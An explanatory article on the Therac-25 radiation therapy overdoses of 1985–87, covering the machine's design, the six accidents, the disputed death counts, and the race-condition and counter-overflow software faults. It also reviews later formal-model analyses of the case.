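# The Therac-25 radiation accidents: a software failure with no attacker

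## The machine, the six accidents and the terms

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian government-owned company, sold to cancer clinics in the United States and Canada in the 1980s. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive radiation overdoses, and some of them died of their injuries. Nobody had tampered with the machine. Errors in its software let the beam come on at full strength when the machine was not set up for it, and AECL had left out much of the protective hardware that stopped the beam on an earlier model.

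Almost everything later writers know about the case comes from one article, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). Leveson, then at the University of Washington, specialised in software safety, and Turner was at the University of California, Irvine. They repeat a description of the accidents as the worst in the 35-year history of medical accelerators.

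### Two beams from one machine

A medical linear accelerator speeds up electrons and forms them into a beam that destroys tumour tissue. For a tumour near the skin, the clinic can aim the electrons straight at it. For a deeper one, the machine fires the electrons into a metal target, producing X-rays that continue into the body. The Therac-25 could do both, so a clinic needed only one machine for both treatments. In electron mode the operator could choose an energy between 5 and 25 million electron volts (MeV). X-ray mode had a single setting, 25 MeV. Higher energy moves the point of greatest dose deeper, which spares the healthy tissue above the tumour.

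The beam leaves the accelerator as a thin pencil of electrons, dense enough to injure living tissue, and neither treatment uses it in that form. In electron mode, two electromagnets swept the beam across the treatment area in perpendicular directions, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) training slides *Prevention of accidental exposure in radiotherapy* describe. In X-ray mode, the electrons hit the target, and the X-rays then passed through a flattening filter, which is shaped like an upside-down ice-cream cone and evens out the dose across the field. The filter absorbs most of the X-rays, so the electron current had to be about 100 times higher than in electron mode to deliver a useful dose.

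A turntable held the equipment for each job and rotated the right pieces into the beam's path. The electron position held the scanning magnets and an ion chamber, which measures the radiation passing through it. The X-ray position held the target, the flattening filter and a separate ion chamber. In a third position, used for aiming, a stainless steel mirror reflected ordinary light along the path the beam would take, so that the operator could see on the patient's skin where the treatment would land. This field-light position had no ion chamber because the designers expected no beam there. Three small switches signaled the turntable's position to the computer, which both moved the turntable and checked that it had arrived.

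The danger comes from that factor of 100. If the machine produces the current it needs for X-rays while the turntable is out of the X-ray position, no target converts the electrons, no filter absorbs them, and the electron beam hits the patient directly. Leveson and Turner call a turntable in the wrong position the basic hazard of dual-mode machines.

Investigators later identified two ways the Therac-25 had fired its beam with the turntable in the wrong position. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator corrected a prescription quickly, and the machine fired at X-ray strength with the turntable in the electron position. At Yakima, Washington, in 1987, a software counter rolled over to zero at the wrong moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in the field-light position, where there was only a mirror to scatter it.

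Beam current explains only part of the harm, because an unspread beam also concentrates the dose. One of the Tyler patients was prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed dose; 100 rads equal one gray) over a field of 10 by 17 centimetres. He instead received an overdose on a spot about a centimetre across, in less than a second.

### From the Therac-6 to the Therac-25

AECL began building accelerators with a French company, CGR, in the early 1970s. Their first was the Therac-6, a 6 MeV machine that produced only X-rays. The Therac-20 followed, a 20 MeV machine that could produce X-rays or electrons. The partners made each one by adding a PDP-11, a minicomputer from the Digital Equipment Corporation, to an older CGR machine (the Neptune for the Therac-6 and the Sagittaire for the Therac-20). Hospitals had used the older machines without a computer, and the new versions could still run without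 one. The computer made them more convenient to operate, and they kept the industry's standard hardware protections.

In the mid-1970s AECL developed a "double-pass" design that folds the long path electrons need to pick up speed, which made the machine smaller and cheaper to produce. Barbara Wade Rose, who interviewed several of the hospital physicists for her magazine article *Fatal Dose* (1994), compares the machine to a giant kitchen mixer, seven feet high, with the treatment table where the bowl would go. AECL had a prototype in 1976 that used wired circuits for the work the computer would later do. The partnership with CGR lapsed in 1981, and the fully computerised Therac-25 came on the market in late 1982.

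The Therac-25 also had a PDP-11, but AECL designed this machine around the computer from the start and gave the software much of the protective work that circuits and mechanical devices had done on the Therac-20. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from Therac-6 code that dated back to 1972. He used assembly language, which spells out the processor's individual instructions. Since the Therac-6 had no electron mode, AECL borrowed Therac-20 routines for it. AECL's quality assurance manager was apparently unaware of this. The borrowing came to light only after one of the Therac-25 accidents, when a physicist found the same error in the Therac-20, where hardware had kept it harmless. Leveson (2017), in the thirty-year retrospective *The Therac-25*, describes much of the code as coming from the Therac-20, which is simpler than the 1993 account.

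AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, five in the United States and six in Canada, and the first went into use in 1983. They seem to have harmed nobody for two years. The clinic in Tyler treated more than 500 patients before its first serious accident. According to Huff's *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25* (2003), a teaching case, clinics kept all eleven machines in service after AECL refitted them in 1987, and nobody reported another accident.

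### The six overdoses

The usual dose for a single treatment is about 200 rads. A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it. The effect of a dose to a small area depends on which tissue the beam hits, which is why some of these patients survived doses that look fatal. Leveson and Turner give the prescribed dose for only two of the six treatments, so the usual dose is the comparison for the other four.

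| Place | Date | Dose intended (rads) | Dose estimated (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia | 3 June 1985 | About 200 (usual dose) | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of one arm; died in a road crash in 1990 |
| Hamilton, Ontario | 26 July 1985 | About 200 (usual dose) | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of cancer on 3 November 1985 |
| Yakima, Washington | December 1985 | About 200 (usual dose) | No figure; much less than at Yakima in 1987 | Skin ulcer and dead tissue, repaired by surgery; alive in 1993 with minor disability |
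| Tyler, Texas | 21 March 1986 | 180 | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications of the overdose five months later |
| Tyler, Texas | 11 April 1986 | About 200 (usual dose) | About 25,000 in AECL's re-creation | Brain injury; died of the overdose on 1 May 1986 |
| Yakima, Washington | 17 January 1987 | 86 | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April 1987 of complications of the overdose; already had terminal cancer |

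The dose estimates are less certain than their neat ranges suggest. The Marietta clinic had switched off the printout of each treatment, so there was no paper record of the dose. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, estimated the dose from the injury and did not believe that less than 8,000 rads could have caused it. The beam had left a red patch on the woman's chest and a matching one on her back, where it came out.

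Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, re-created the fault and at first measured only 804 rads. He then realised that his ion chamber had saturated, meaning it was receiving more radiation than it could measure. After adjusting the set-up, he could say that the dose was above 4,000 rads. AECL ran the same test on its own machine and measured 25,000 rads.

These two results may not conflict, because Hager's was only a lower limit. But other clinics also simulated the faults, and their totals varied enormously. The machine delivered its beam in pulses and took about 0.3 seconds to shut itself off. The software set very different starting pulse rates on different machines, so the number of pulses delivered in that time differed too. Leveson and Turner conclude that nobody can establish the exact dose any of the victims received. The scale of the overdoses is clear, though, since every available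 estimate is around a hundred times the intended dose.

The causes are less certain than retellings suggest. Investigators tied the two Tyler accidents to the quick correction of a prescription and the 1987 Yakima accident to the counter. Leveson and Turner found no way to determine which software errors, if any, caused the Marietta, Hamilton and first Yakima accidents. Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought the same fault probably caused the Hamilton accident and the 1987 Yakima accident. The two Yakima patients had similar striped burns, which suggests that their accidents may also have shared a cause.

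Rose presents the counter error as the established cause of the Hamilton accident and both Yakima accidents, which is more than the evidence supports. Only the two Tyler accidents are known to have followed the sequence that the IAEA's *Accident prevention in case of radiotherapy equipment malfunction* describes as "a typical event".

### How many died

The documents support a count of three deaths from the radiation. Two were the Tyler patients, and neither case is in serious doubt. The man treated in April 1986 died first, and his autopsy showed acute radiation injury to the brain. The man treated in March died almost four months after him.

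The death of the Yakima patient in 1987 is harder to classify because he already had terminal cancer. Leveson and Turner attribute it to complications related to the overdose, while Rose attributes it to the cancer and the overdose together. His family sued, arguing that the overdose had hastened his death, but the parties settled out of court, so no judge or jury decided the point. Counting him among the deaths seems right, provided one remembers that he was already dying and the radiation shortened his life.

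Accounts that count four deaths usually include the Hamilton patient. She died just over three months after her overdose, but of an extremely aggressive cancer. The autopsy found that, had she lived, she would have needed a total hip replacement because of the radiation.

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) counts three deaths in *Prevention of Accidental Exposures*. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) lists four deaths and two lifelong injuries, and dates all six accidents to 1986 and 1987, although three happened in 1985. Create Digital, an Australian engineering site, also counts four deaths and describes the doses at Marietta and Hamilton as fatal. The Marietta patient lived for another five years and, Rose reports, kept driving after losing the use of one arm until a truck hit her car.

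Davidz and Brackett report five deaths in *Medical Radiation*, a case study in an online reference work for systems engineers, but don't list them. The only way to get five from these six patients is to count everyone who had died by 1990, including the woman in the road crash.

### What Leveson and Turner could see

Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* (1995), the Therac-25 appendix to her textbook *Safeware*, that no official inquiry examined the accidents as a whole. Presidential commissions had done this for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. She and Turner relied instead on lawsuit filings, depositions (sworn testimony taken before a trial), letters between AECL and its customers, and the files of the American and Canadian regulators. They tried to report only what they could document from original sources, and looked for a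 second source on the more important facts. They also warned that the documents might be wrong.

Leveson and Turner could not get detailed information on how AECL developed its software, managed the project or controlled quality, and had to infer most of it from remarks in letters and testimony. AECL treated the software design as proprietary, so they pieced together a rough picture of the program from documents that came out of the accidents and repairs. Their explanation of the Tyler error, for instance, is a clarified version of what AECL told the FDA, and they say it leaves questions unanswered.

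Little is known about the programmer. He left AECL in 1986, and none of the AECL employees whom lawyers questioned in one of the lawsuits could describe his education or experience. The lawyers tried to question him, but the parties settled the case first. According to Huff, AECL and the clinics settled all of the suits, so no trial made AECL's internal records public.

The evidence is also uneven across the accidents. Tyler is the best understood, largely because Hager kept investigating. Nobody investigated Marietta carefully. The 1993 article is a strong source for what happened in the treatment rooms and for what AECL, the hospitals and the regulators wrote to one another. It is a much weaker source for why AECL built the machine as it did, and claims about the company's motives or its programmer's competence rest on inference.

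### Terms

A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as a full-strength beam with the turntable in the wrong place. Harm may not follow, because the treatment table might be empty. Usage varies a little. Huff, for example, calls the overdose itself a hazard.

An *interlock* is a device or check that prevents a dangerous action unless set conditions are met. A switch that cuts power to the beam whenever the turntable is out of position is a hardware interlock. Code that checks the turntable's position before starting the beam is a software interlock, as were many of the interlocks on the Therac-25.

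*Reliability* is how consistently a part does what its designers specified. The Therac-25's software was very reliable in this sense. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that it worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone.

*Safety* is freedom from unintended harm, and it is a property of the whole system. The Therac-20 contained some of the same flawed code but hurt no one, because its hardware kept the beam off. Leveson concluded in her 2017 article that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe.

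*Security* is protection against deliberate harm. An *adversary* is a person or group that looks for a system's weaknesses and uses them to cause such harm. The operator at Tyler exposed a weakness by typing fast, but she was not an adversary because she was trying to treat her patients.

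## How editing a prescription led to an overdose

### Two treatments at Tyler

By March 1986 the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler had run its Therac-25 for two years, and the operator had become quick at the keyboard. She worked at a terminal outside the shielded treatment room, where she entered the patient's identification, the mode, the energy, the dose and the positions she had already set by hand on the machine. The computer compared the typed positions with the real ones and displayed "verified" when they matched.

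Before AECL installed the first machine, operators complained that typing all this took too long, so AECL let them press the return key to copy a value instead of retyping it. Operators could then move quickly through the whole form by pressing return repeatedly. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, connects this shortcut with several of the accidents.

On 21 March a man arrived for his ninth treatment after surgery to remove a tumour from his back. Rose identifies him as Ray Cox, an oilfield worker. He was due a 22 MeV electron beam, but the operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She pressed the up-arrow key to move the cursor back to the mode and changed it. Everything else on the form was right, so she pressed return several times to reach the command line at the bottom of the screen.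 The display read "beam ready", and she pressed "B" to turn the beam on.

After a moment the machine shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the side of the machine defined this as "dose input 2", and the clinic had no document that explained it further. An AECL technician later testified that the message meant a dose too high or too low. According to *Medical Devices*, AECL had expected such messages to appear only during its own development work. The beam had saturated the dose monitor, which showed a large underdose, so the operator pressed the key to proceed and the machine fired again.

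Cox had felt a thump and heat, as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back, and heard a buzzing sound. He had been treated eight times before and knew this was wrong. He was getting up to find help when the machine fired again, and he felt as if his hand was leaving his body. He went to the door and pounded on it. The operator did not know anything was wrong until then, because the video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken. A doctor found the skin over the treatment area intensely red, suspected an electric shock and sent him home. The clinic treated other patients on the machine for the rest of the day.

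His estimated dose, 16,500 to 25,000 rads, was about 92 to 139 times the 180 rads in his prescription. His doctors had planned a total of 6,000 rads over six and a half weeks, so one small spot on his back may have absorbed three or four times that total.

AECL engineers spent the next day testing the machine and could not produce a Malfunction 54. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm looked for one and found nothing. The clinic resumed treating patients on 7 April.

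Four days later, on a Friday, the same operator prepared Verdon Kidd, a 66-year-old bus driver, for a 10 MeV electron treatment of a skin cancer on the side of his face. She again typed "x", corrected it with the up-arrow key, pressed return down to the command line, saw "beam ready" and turned on the beam. Malfunction 54 appeared within seconds. The intercom worked this time, and she heard a loud noise from the machine, then Kidd moaning for help. He described a flash of light and a sizzling sound like frying eggs, and told her the side of his face felt like fire.

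### One program, many tasks

The program that read the operator's keystrokes also set up the machine and fired the beam. Its only programmer also wrote the small operating system it ran on, instead of using a standard one. Leveson and Turner describe its structure in another sidebar, *Therac-25 software development and design*.

The software ran on a PDP-11/23 with 32K of memory. Every tenth of a second, a scheduler ran the critical tasks first and the others in whatever time remained. A critical task called Treat guided each treatment from one phase to the next. Other tasks handled the keyboard, steered the beam, moved the turntable and checked the machine's status. The tasks took turns on one processor, but they switched so quickly that they effectively ran at the same time.

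The tasks passed information to one another through shared variables, which are places in memory that more than one task can read and change, and they had no other way to synchronize. Testing a variable and setting it were separate operations, so a second task could change the value after the first had read it but before the first had acted on it. A program built this way is prone to race conditions, which are errors in which the result depends on the order or timing of events the program does not control, such as how fast someone types.

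AECL's development process was poorly suited to finding errors of this kind. The company seems to have produced very little documentation during development, so a second reader would have had little to check the code against. It did a small amount of testing on a simulator and most of the rest on the complete machine. Its quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Hours of use are weak evidence that software has no timing errors, because operators can work for years without entering the sequence of keystrokes that triggers one.

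Treat consisted of eight subroutines, and a variable called Tphase determined which of them ran. While Tphase was 1, Treat ran Datent (short for data entry), which set the machine up for the prescription. Once the prescription was complete, Datent changed Tphase to 3. Treat then tested the set-up, and Datent did not run again.

Datent got the operator's input from the keyboard handler, a separate task. The handler set a shared variable, the completion flag, when the cursor reached the command line at the bottom of the screen. It also encoded the operator's choice of mode and energy in two bytes. Datent used the high byte to look up the beam settings in a table, and another task, Hand, used the low byte to position the turntable.

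A single letter on the screen controlled the beam through one software task and the turntable through another. Leveson and Turner found no sign that the software checked whether the beam and turntable settings matched.

### Eight seconds

Once Datent found a mode and an energy, it loaded the beam settings and called a subroutine named Magnet, which set the bending magnets that steer the electrons. Each magnet needed time to settle, so after setting each one, Magnet called another subroutine, Ptime, to wait. Setting all the magnets took about eight seconds.

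The programmer had allowed for an operator changing the prescription during those eight seconds. Ptime checked for edits while it waited, and an edit to the mode or energy sent the program back to Datent to start again. But Ptime made this check only while a flag was on. Magnet turned the flag on before setting the first magnet, and Ptime turned it off at the end of its first wait, so Ptime missed any edits made while the other magnets were being set.

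Leveson and Turner published a simplified version of the three routines. This one is shorter still:

```
Datent (runs while Tphase is 1)
    if there is a mode and an energy:
        use the HIGH byte to load the beam settings
        run Magnet                    # about 8 seconds
        if Magnet found an edit: stop, and start Datent again
    if the completion flag is on:
        Tphase = 3                    # data entry is over

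Magnet
    magnet flag = ON
    for each bending magnet:
        set the magnet
        run Ptime
        if Ptime found an edit: go back to Datent

Ptime
    while waiting for the magnet to settle:
        if magnet flag is ON, look for an edit
        if there is one: go back to Magnet
    magnet flag = OFF                 # the error: too early
```

From the second magnet onwards, the program no longer checked for edits. The operator's correction still appeared on the screen and changed the two-byte code. Hand used the new low byte to move the turntable, but Datent had already used the old high byte and did not read the new one.

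Nobody logged the operator's keystrokes, so the clock times below are illustrative. The order of events and the eight-second limit come from Leveson and Turner's account.

| Time | Operator | Program and machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Types "x" | The keyboard handler stores the code for X-rays. Datent loads the X-ray beam settings and calls Magnet. |
| 1–4 s | Presses return down to the command line | The handler turns on the completion flag. The first magnet settles, and Ptime turns off the magnet flag. |
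| 5 s | Moves the cursor up and changes "x" to "e" | The handler stores the code for electrons. Hand moves the turntable to the electron position. Ptime does not look for the edit. |
| 7 s | Presses return back down to the command line | The screen shows a correct electron prescription. |
| 8 s | Waits | The last magnet settles. Datent has no record of an edit and finds the completion flag on, so it sets Tphase to 3. The beam settings are still those for X-rays. |
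| A little later | Sees "beam ready" and presses "B" | The beam fires at X-ray strength with the turntable in the electron position. It shuts off after about 0.3 seconds, and Malfunction 54 appears. |

In Rose's article, the eight seconds begin when the operator reaches the end of the prescription. Leveson and Turner count from the entry of the mode, which means that the operator went down the form, back up and down again within eight seconds. Their version fits the code better, because Datent started the magnets as soon as it had a mode and an energy, without waiting for the rest of the form. It also explains why the return-key shortcut was so important, since hardly anyone could have moved through the form that quickly without it.

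The completion flag was also flawed because it recorded only that the cursor had reached the command line, not whether it was still there. If the operator was still editing when the magnets finished, Datent could read the flag as on and end data entry before she was done.

The published explanation has gaps. In Leveson and Turner's pseudocode, Magnet and Datent test for a changed mode after each wait. Read literally, those tests would have caught the Tyler edit, but the paper's prose makes clear that nothing did. Most likely, both routines relied on what Ptime had found, as the version above assumes. The explanation also does not show why the fault depended on fast editing. If Datent never ran again once data entry had closed, a correction made after ten or twenty seconds should have been missed too. Some other part of the program presumably caught the slower corrections.

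### Typing fast enough

After Kidd's accident, Hager took the machine out of service and called AECL. Then he and the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done, tried to reproduce the fault. Rose describes them staying at the console that Friday evening after everyone else had left. For hours they repeatedly went to the bottom of the form and back up to change "x" to "e", until Malfunction 54 appeared.

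The fault depended on how fast the prescription was edited. Hager had to practice before he could type quickly enough to bring up the message whenever he wanted, and he could measure the dose only after that. An AECL engineer called the next day to say that he could not reproduce the fault. Hager explained that the engineer had to type faster. AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine and had measured the dose within two days of the accident.

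This probably also explains why the tests in March failed to reproduce the fault, since engineers who retype a prescription carefully will take longer than eight seconds. The fault was more likely to appear for an experienced operator than for a cautious one. The Tyler operator had become faster with practice, which may be why the machine had treated more than 500 patients there before the first serious accident.

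AECL's quality control manager testified in one of the Tyler lawsuits that the company had found an earlier problem with the same key, "cursor up," at the Marietta clinic and one other clinic in early 1985, and again that summer. Both times the problem appeared in service mode, which technicians use for maintenance, and AECL thought it had fixed the software. Leveson and Turner could not determine whether those problems were related to the Tyler accidents.

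Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiation therapy centre, independently confirmed the Tyler fault on a Therac-20. After hearing about the fault, he tried to reproduce it on his own machine, but at first he could not. The centre used the machine for teaching, and he had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students arrived, sometimes three times a week, and then stopped for months. New students made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Two months after he started looking, Borger found that certain editing sequences went with the blown fuses and that the same error was the cause.

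On the Therac-20, separate circuits monitored the scanning that spreads the electron beam, and they kept the beam from turning on when this error occurred. This suggests that the scanning magnets were not sweeping the beam. If the same was true at Tyler, it would explain why the dose fell on such a small spot.

Buckleton, Bright and colleagues (2022) use Hager's discovery in an argument about how to find errors in code. Their paper, *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing*, discusses software that interprets DNA evidence in criminal trials, where defence lawyers often ask for an independent review of the source code. They print a simplified version of the Therac-25 routines, challenge the reader to spot the mistake, and argue that only testing or use could have exposed it.

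Buckleton and colleagues are right about how the error came to light, but the case is much weaker evidence that a review would have missed it. Hager had no access to the code, and there is no record of an independent programmer examining it before the accidents, so nobody knows what one would have found. Buckleton and colleagues also have a stake in the question, since they develop one of the DNA programs concerned.

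### AECL's repair

As its first remedy, AECL wrote to every clinic with a Therac-25 on 15 April 1986, telling them to stop using the up-arrow key, remove its cap and fix the switch contacts open with electrical tape or something similar. Operators who made a mistake then had to reset the form and retype the whole prescription.

For the lasting repair, AECL moved the instruction that turned off the magnet flag from the end of Ptime to the end of Magnet, so that the program checked for edits until the last magnet had settled. Buckleton and colleagues, working from the pseudocode 36 years later, proposed the same change. AECL also added a shared variable that the keyboard handler turned on whenever the cursor was away from the command line. While it was on, Datent did not change Tphase, so the machine could not proceed during an edit.

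Both changes address the sequence that Hager reproduced. Neither checks that the beam settings match the turntable position, so another error that caused a mismatch could still have harmed a patient. The new variable also added to the loosely controlled shared memory that had allowed the fault.

Indivisible test-and-set operations, the standard fix for many race conditions, would not have been enough either, because Ptime turned its flag off in an orderly way but several seconds too soon. Leveson and Turner thought the coding error mattered less than the unsafe design around it, and warned that fixing individual bugs does not make a system safe.

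### What formal models recovered

Decades after Hager's evening at the console, computer scientists began using mathematical models to look for the fault. The usual method, model checking, describes a system as a set of states and the steps between them. A program then searches every possible sequence of steps for one that breaks a stated rule.

Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, instead analysed what the operator could know. Their model gives the operator, the machine and the surroundings each a "local state", the information available to it at a given moment. If two situations leave the operator with the same local state, she cannot tell them apart. They require her knowledge to be sound, meaning that what she knows is true, and adequate, meaning that she can always recognise when the machine is misbehaving.

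By that standard the Therac-25 failed the operator at Tyler. She saw an "e", the word "verified" and "beam ready", just as she would have after a harmless edit, so even a highly skilled operator could not have known whether the edit was harmless. Moses and Shamo used their model to derive a solution and to check it. They assumed that the display was clear and that the operator read it correctly. These assumptions isolate the information that was missing from the screen, but they leave out the effect of working every day with a machine that stopped for minor reasons.

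Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, compared the Therac-25 with the Therac-20. They modelled each machine as three small components running together: a terminal, a beam and a turntable. The operator was part of the model too. She chose "x" or "e", pressed enter, waited for "beam ready" and pressed "b". The safety rule was that whenever an X-ray beam had just fired, the flattening filter had to be in place. In the notation of temporal logic this is

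G(XFIRED → FLATMODE)

where G means "at every moment" and the arrow means "implies".

As long as the operator followed the expected steps, the model checker found no way to break the rule in either machine's design. The Therac-25 would therefore have passed a verification that assumed the operator never made typing errors.

The machines differed once the researchers allowed the operator to depart from the script. They defined a design's robustness as the largest sets of extra operator steps it can tolerate without breaking the safety rule, and computed these sets for both machines with the operator limited to firing the beam once. The Therac-20 tolerated every set of steps that the Therac-25 tolerated, and more. To represent the hardware interlocks, its beam component had an additional state in which it waited for the filter to rotate into place before switching to X-rays. If an operator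 typed "e", moved the cursor up and typed "x", the modelled Therac-25 could fire the beam before the filter was in place, but the modelled Therac-20 could not.

This is a real hazard, and it ends in the same dangerous state as the Tyler accidents, an X-ray-strength beam with no filter in its path, but the edit runs in the opposite direction. At Tyler the operator changed X-ray to electron, and the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at its X-ray settings. In the model the operator changes electron to X-ray, and the beam switches to X-ray strength before the turntable has moved the filter into place. Meira-Góes and colleagues write that the bug they found was responsible for the real overdoses, but their model can't support that claim.

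The difference affects their proposed repair. They redesigned the terminal to ignore all keystrokes from the moment "beam ready" appears until the turntable is in position, and showed that this made the Therac-25 exactly as robust as the Therac-20. On the real machine, this would probably not have saved Cox or Kidd, because the turntable was already where the corrected prescription required and the beam settings were wrong.

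The model cannot represent that kind of mismatch. It contains no clock times, so it leaves out the eight seconds. It also omits the bending magnets, the flag that Ptime turned off and the two-byte code. It does capture the more general weakness that the beam and turntable settings could fail to match after an edit, and that only the older machine had hardware that prevented the beam from firing when this happened.

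In *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026) reused the 2023 models. Most of the extra steps that a computer can add to a model are physically meaningless, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the system. To narrow these down, Shih and colleagues asked two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to pick out the steps that could plausibly happen. An ordinary exhaustive check then determined which combinations of those steps were safe.

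For the Therac-25 there were 64 conceivable steps. GPT-5.2 selected nine, and the check found that the machine could tolerate seven of them together. Pressing enter repeatedly was harmless, but it was unsafe for the operator to type "e" and stay at the point where she chooses a mode, so that she could choose again. Shih and colleagues describe this as the exact race condition behind the real accidents. This result has the same limits as the 2023 one, because the underlying models are the same. The simplified operator has four actions ("x", "e", enter and "b") and no up-arrow key, so the model reduces the whole correction to a second choice of mode.

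The language models were also unreliable at selecting steps, which was their only task. When the researchers inspected the selections by hand, they judged six of GPT-5.2's nine steps feasible, but only eight of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 21. Infeasible selections mostly waste computing time, since the exhaustive check still has to approve each combination. Leaving out a plausible step is more dangerous, because the check never examines that step.

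The Therac-25 is an easy test of the method because it is among the most widely discussed software failures, and both language models' training data very probably included descriptions of the accidents. One model's output included an operator who changes the mode, but this is weak evidence that the method would find a fault nobody had yet written about.

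## How a counter overflow skipped a position check

### The second accident at Yakima

On 17 January 1987, nine months after Kidd's accident at Tyler, a Therac-25 overdosed a man at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State. This time the operator had not edited the prescription. The man was due to receive 86 rads in total, from two brief exposures of 4 and 3 rads to check on film that the beam was aimed correctly and then an X-ray treatment of 79 rads.

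The film exposures went as planned. The operator then went into the treatment room to take out the film and check the patient's position. He used a hand control to rotate the turntable to the field-light position and check the aim. He had to give a "set" command to return the turntable to the X-ray position, either with a button on the hand control or by typing it at the console outside. Nobody established which he did. He also forgot to remove the film from under the patient.

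The console displayed "beam ready", and the operator pressed "B". The beam came on, but the console showed no dose. After five or six seconds the machine paused with a message that may have vanished before he could read it. He pressed the key to proceed, and the machine paused again, this time displaying "flatness" as the reason. Over the intercom he heard the patient say something he couldn't make out. When he went in, the patient said his chest was burning. The console still showed 7 rads, the total of the two film exposures.

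Later that day a burn appeared over the whole treatment area, and within four days it had turned into stripes that matched the slots in the machine's blocking tray. The burn was much wider than those at Tyler, which is consistent with the field-light mirror having scattered the beam.

AECL's engineers tested the machine and found it working perfectly. They suspected the beam had come on with the turntable in the field-light position but could not reproduce this. Meanwhile the hospital's physicist put a film in the beam, left the turntable in that position and fired twice at X-ray settings. The result looked like the film the operator had forgotten. AECL checked the hardware for a week before it turned to the software and found an error that could explain the accident. Its preliminary measurements gave 4,000 to 5,000 rads per firing, so the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads from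 two firings, about 93 to 116 times his prescription.

### A flag that counted

The error was in the stage after data entry. Once the prescription was complete, Tphase became 3 and Treat ran the Set-Up Test subroutine repeatedly until the machine was ready. Each pass added one to a shared variable, Class3, and then checked another, F$mal, which recorded faults. If F$mal was zero, Set-Up Test changed Tphase to 2 and the treatment could go ahead.

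A separate task, the housekeeper, did the actual checking. It read Class3 first. If Class3 was anything but zero, the housekeeper compared the turntable's position with the prescribed treatment and recorded any mismatch in F$mal. If Class3 was zero, it skipped the comparison. Simplified from the description by Leveson and Turner, the logic was:

```
Set-Up Test (runs while Tphase is 3)
    Class3 = Class3 + 1
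    if F$mal is 0: Tphase = 2          # ready for treatment
    otherwise: run Set-Up Test again

Housekeeper (runs alongside)
    if Class3 is not 0:
        check the turntable
        if it is in the wrong place: record a fault in F$mal
    if Class3 is 0:
        skip the check
```

Class3 was a yes-or-no flag, since any nonzero value meant that the turntable should be checked. But the programmer turned it on by adding one instead of storing a fixed value, and he gave it a single byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 returns the byte to zero, which Rose compares to a car's odometer turning over.

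The table shows the count before and after that point, assuming that Class3 started at zero, the housekeeper runs once per pass, and the turntable is in the field-light position with nothing else wrong.

| Pass | Class3 | Turntable check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 254 | 254 | Runs and records a fault | Set-Up Test repeats; no beam |
| 255 | 255 | Runs and records a fault | Set-Up Test repeats; no beam |
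| 256 | 0 | Skipped | No fault recorded; the treatment can go ahead |
| 257 | 1 | Would run and record a fault | Too late if the program has already left Set-Up Test |

We can only guess why the programmer turned on a flag by adding to it. Course notes from NYU suggest that the PDP-11's instruction for adding one took up less memory than an instruction that stored the number 1. The saving would have been one 16-bit word.

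The counter, Class3, was an internal variable that the operator could not see. Rose wrongly describes it as something the technician could read, with zero meaning the turntable was correctly placed.

Some steps in the accident remain unclear. If the housekeeper had recorded a fault on pass 255, skipping the check on pass 256 would not by itself have erased that record. Something must have cleared it, most likely the "set" command. That would also explain why, in Leveson and Turner's account, the overdose could happen only if the operator pressed "set" at the precise moment when Class3 rolled over.

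It is also unclear why the turntable stayed where it was, since "set" was meant to move it. According to the NYU notes, the Class3 check also prompted the software to correct the turntable's position. If that is right, skipping the check both left the turntable in the field-light position and let the beam fire. By the time the operator pressed the key to proceed, the count would have moved on from zero, so the machine evidently did not repeat the check then.

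### One chance in 256

The odds of hitting the zero are easy to work out under a few assumptions. Suppose that the operator presses "set" at a moment unrelated to the count, so that Class3 is equally likely to hold any of its 256 values. Suppose also that the turntable is in the field-light position, that nothing else is holding up the treatment, and that only the pass under way at that moment matters. The chance of meeting the zero is then 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. Over *n* such presses, the chance of meeting it at least once is

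1 − (255/256)ⁿ

which comes to 32% after 100 presses and passes 50% at the 178th.

If each pass took one of the program's tenth-of-a-second cycles, Class3 returned to zero every 25.6 seconds and stayed there for one cycle. Set-Up Test ran several hundred times during a normal set-up, so the housekeeper probably skipped the check at least once in most treatments. This did no harm as long as the turntable was in the right place or another fault was keeping the beam off.

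The actual risk per treatment must have been far below 1 in 256. According to Rose, the Marietta machine had performed 20,000 irradiations before its accident in June 1985, which seems a lot for a machine about six months old unless the figure counts every separate beam. At 1 in 256, that many irradiations would have produced about 78 overdoses. Even if only one in twenty had ended with "set" pressed from the field-light position, the clinic should have had about four overdoses, but it had one, whose cause is unknown.

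Either operators seldom pressed "set" in the dangerous circumstances, or the accident needed another condition that the published account leaves out. Leveson and Turner describe pressing "set" from the field-light position as the normal end of a set-up, which supports the second explanation. The 1-in-256 figure is probably the chance of just one of several coincidences that the accident required.

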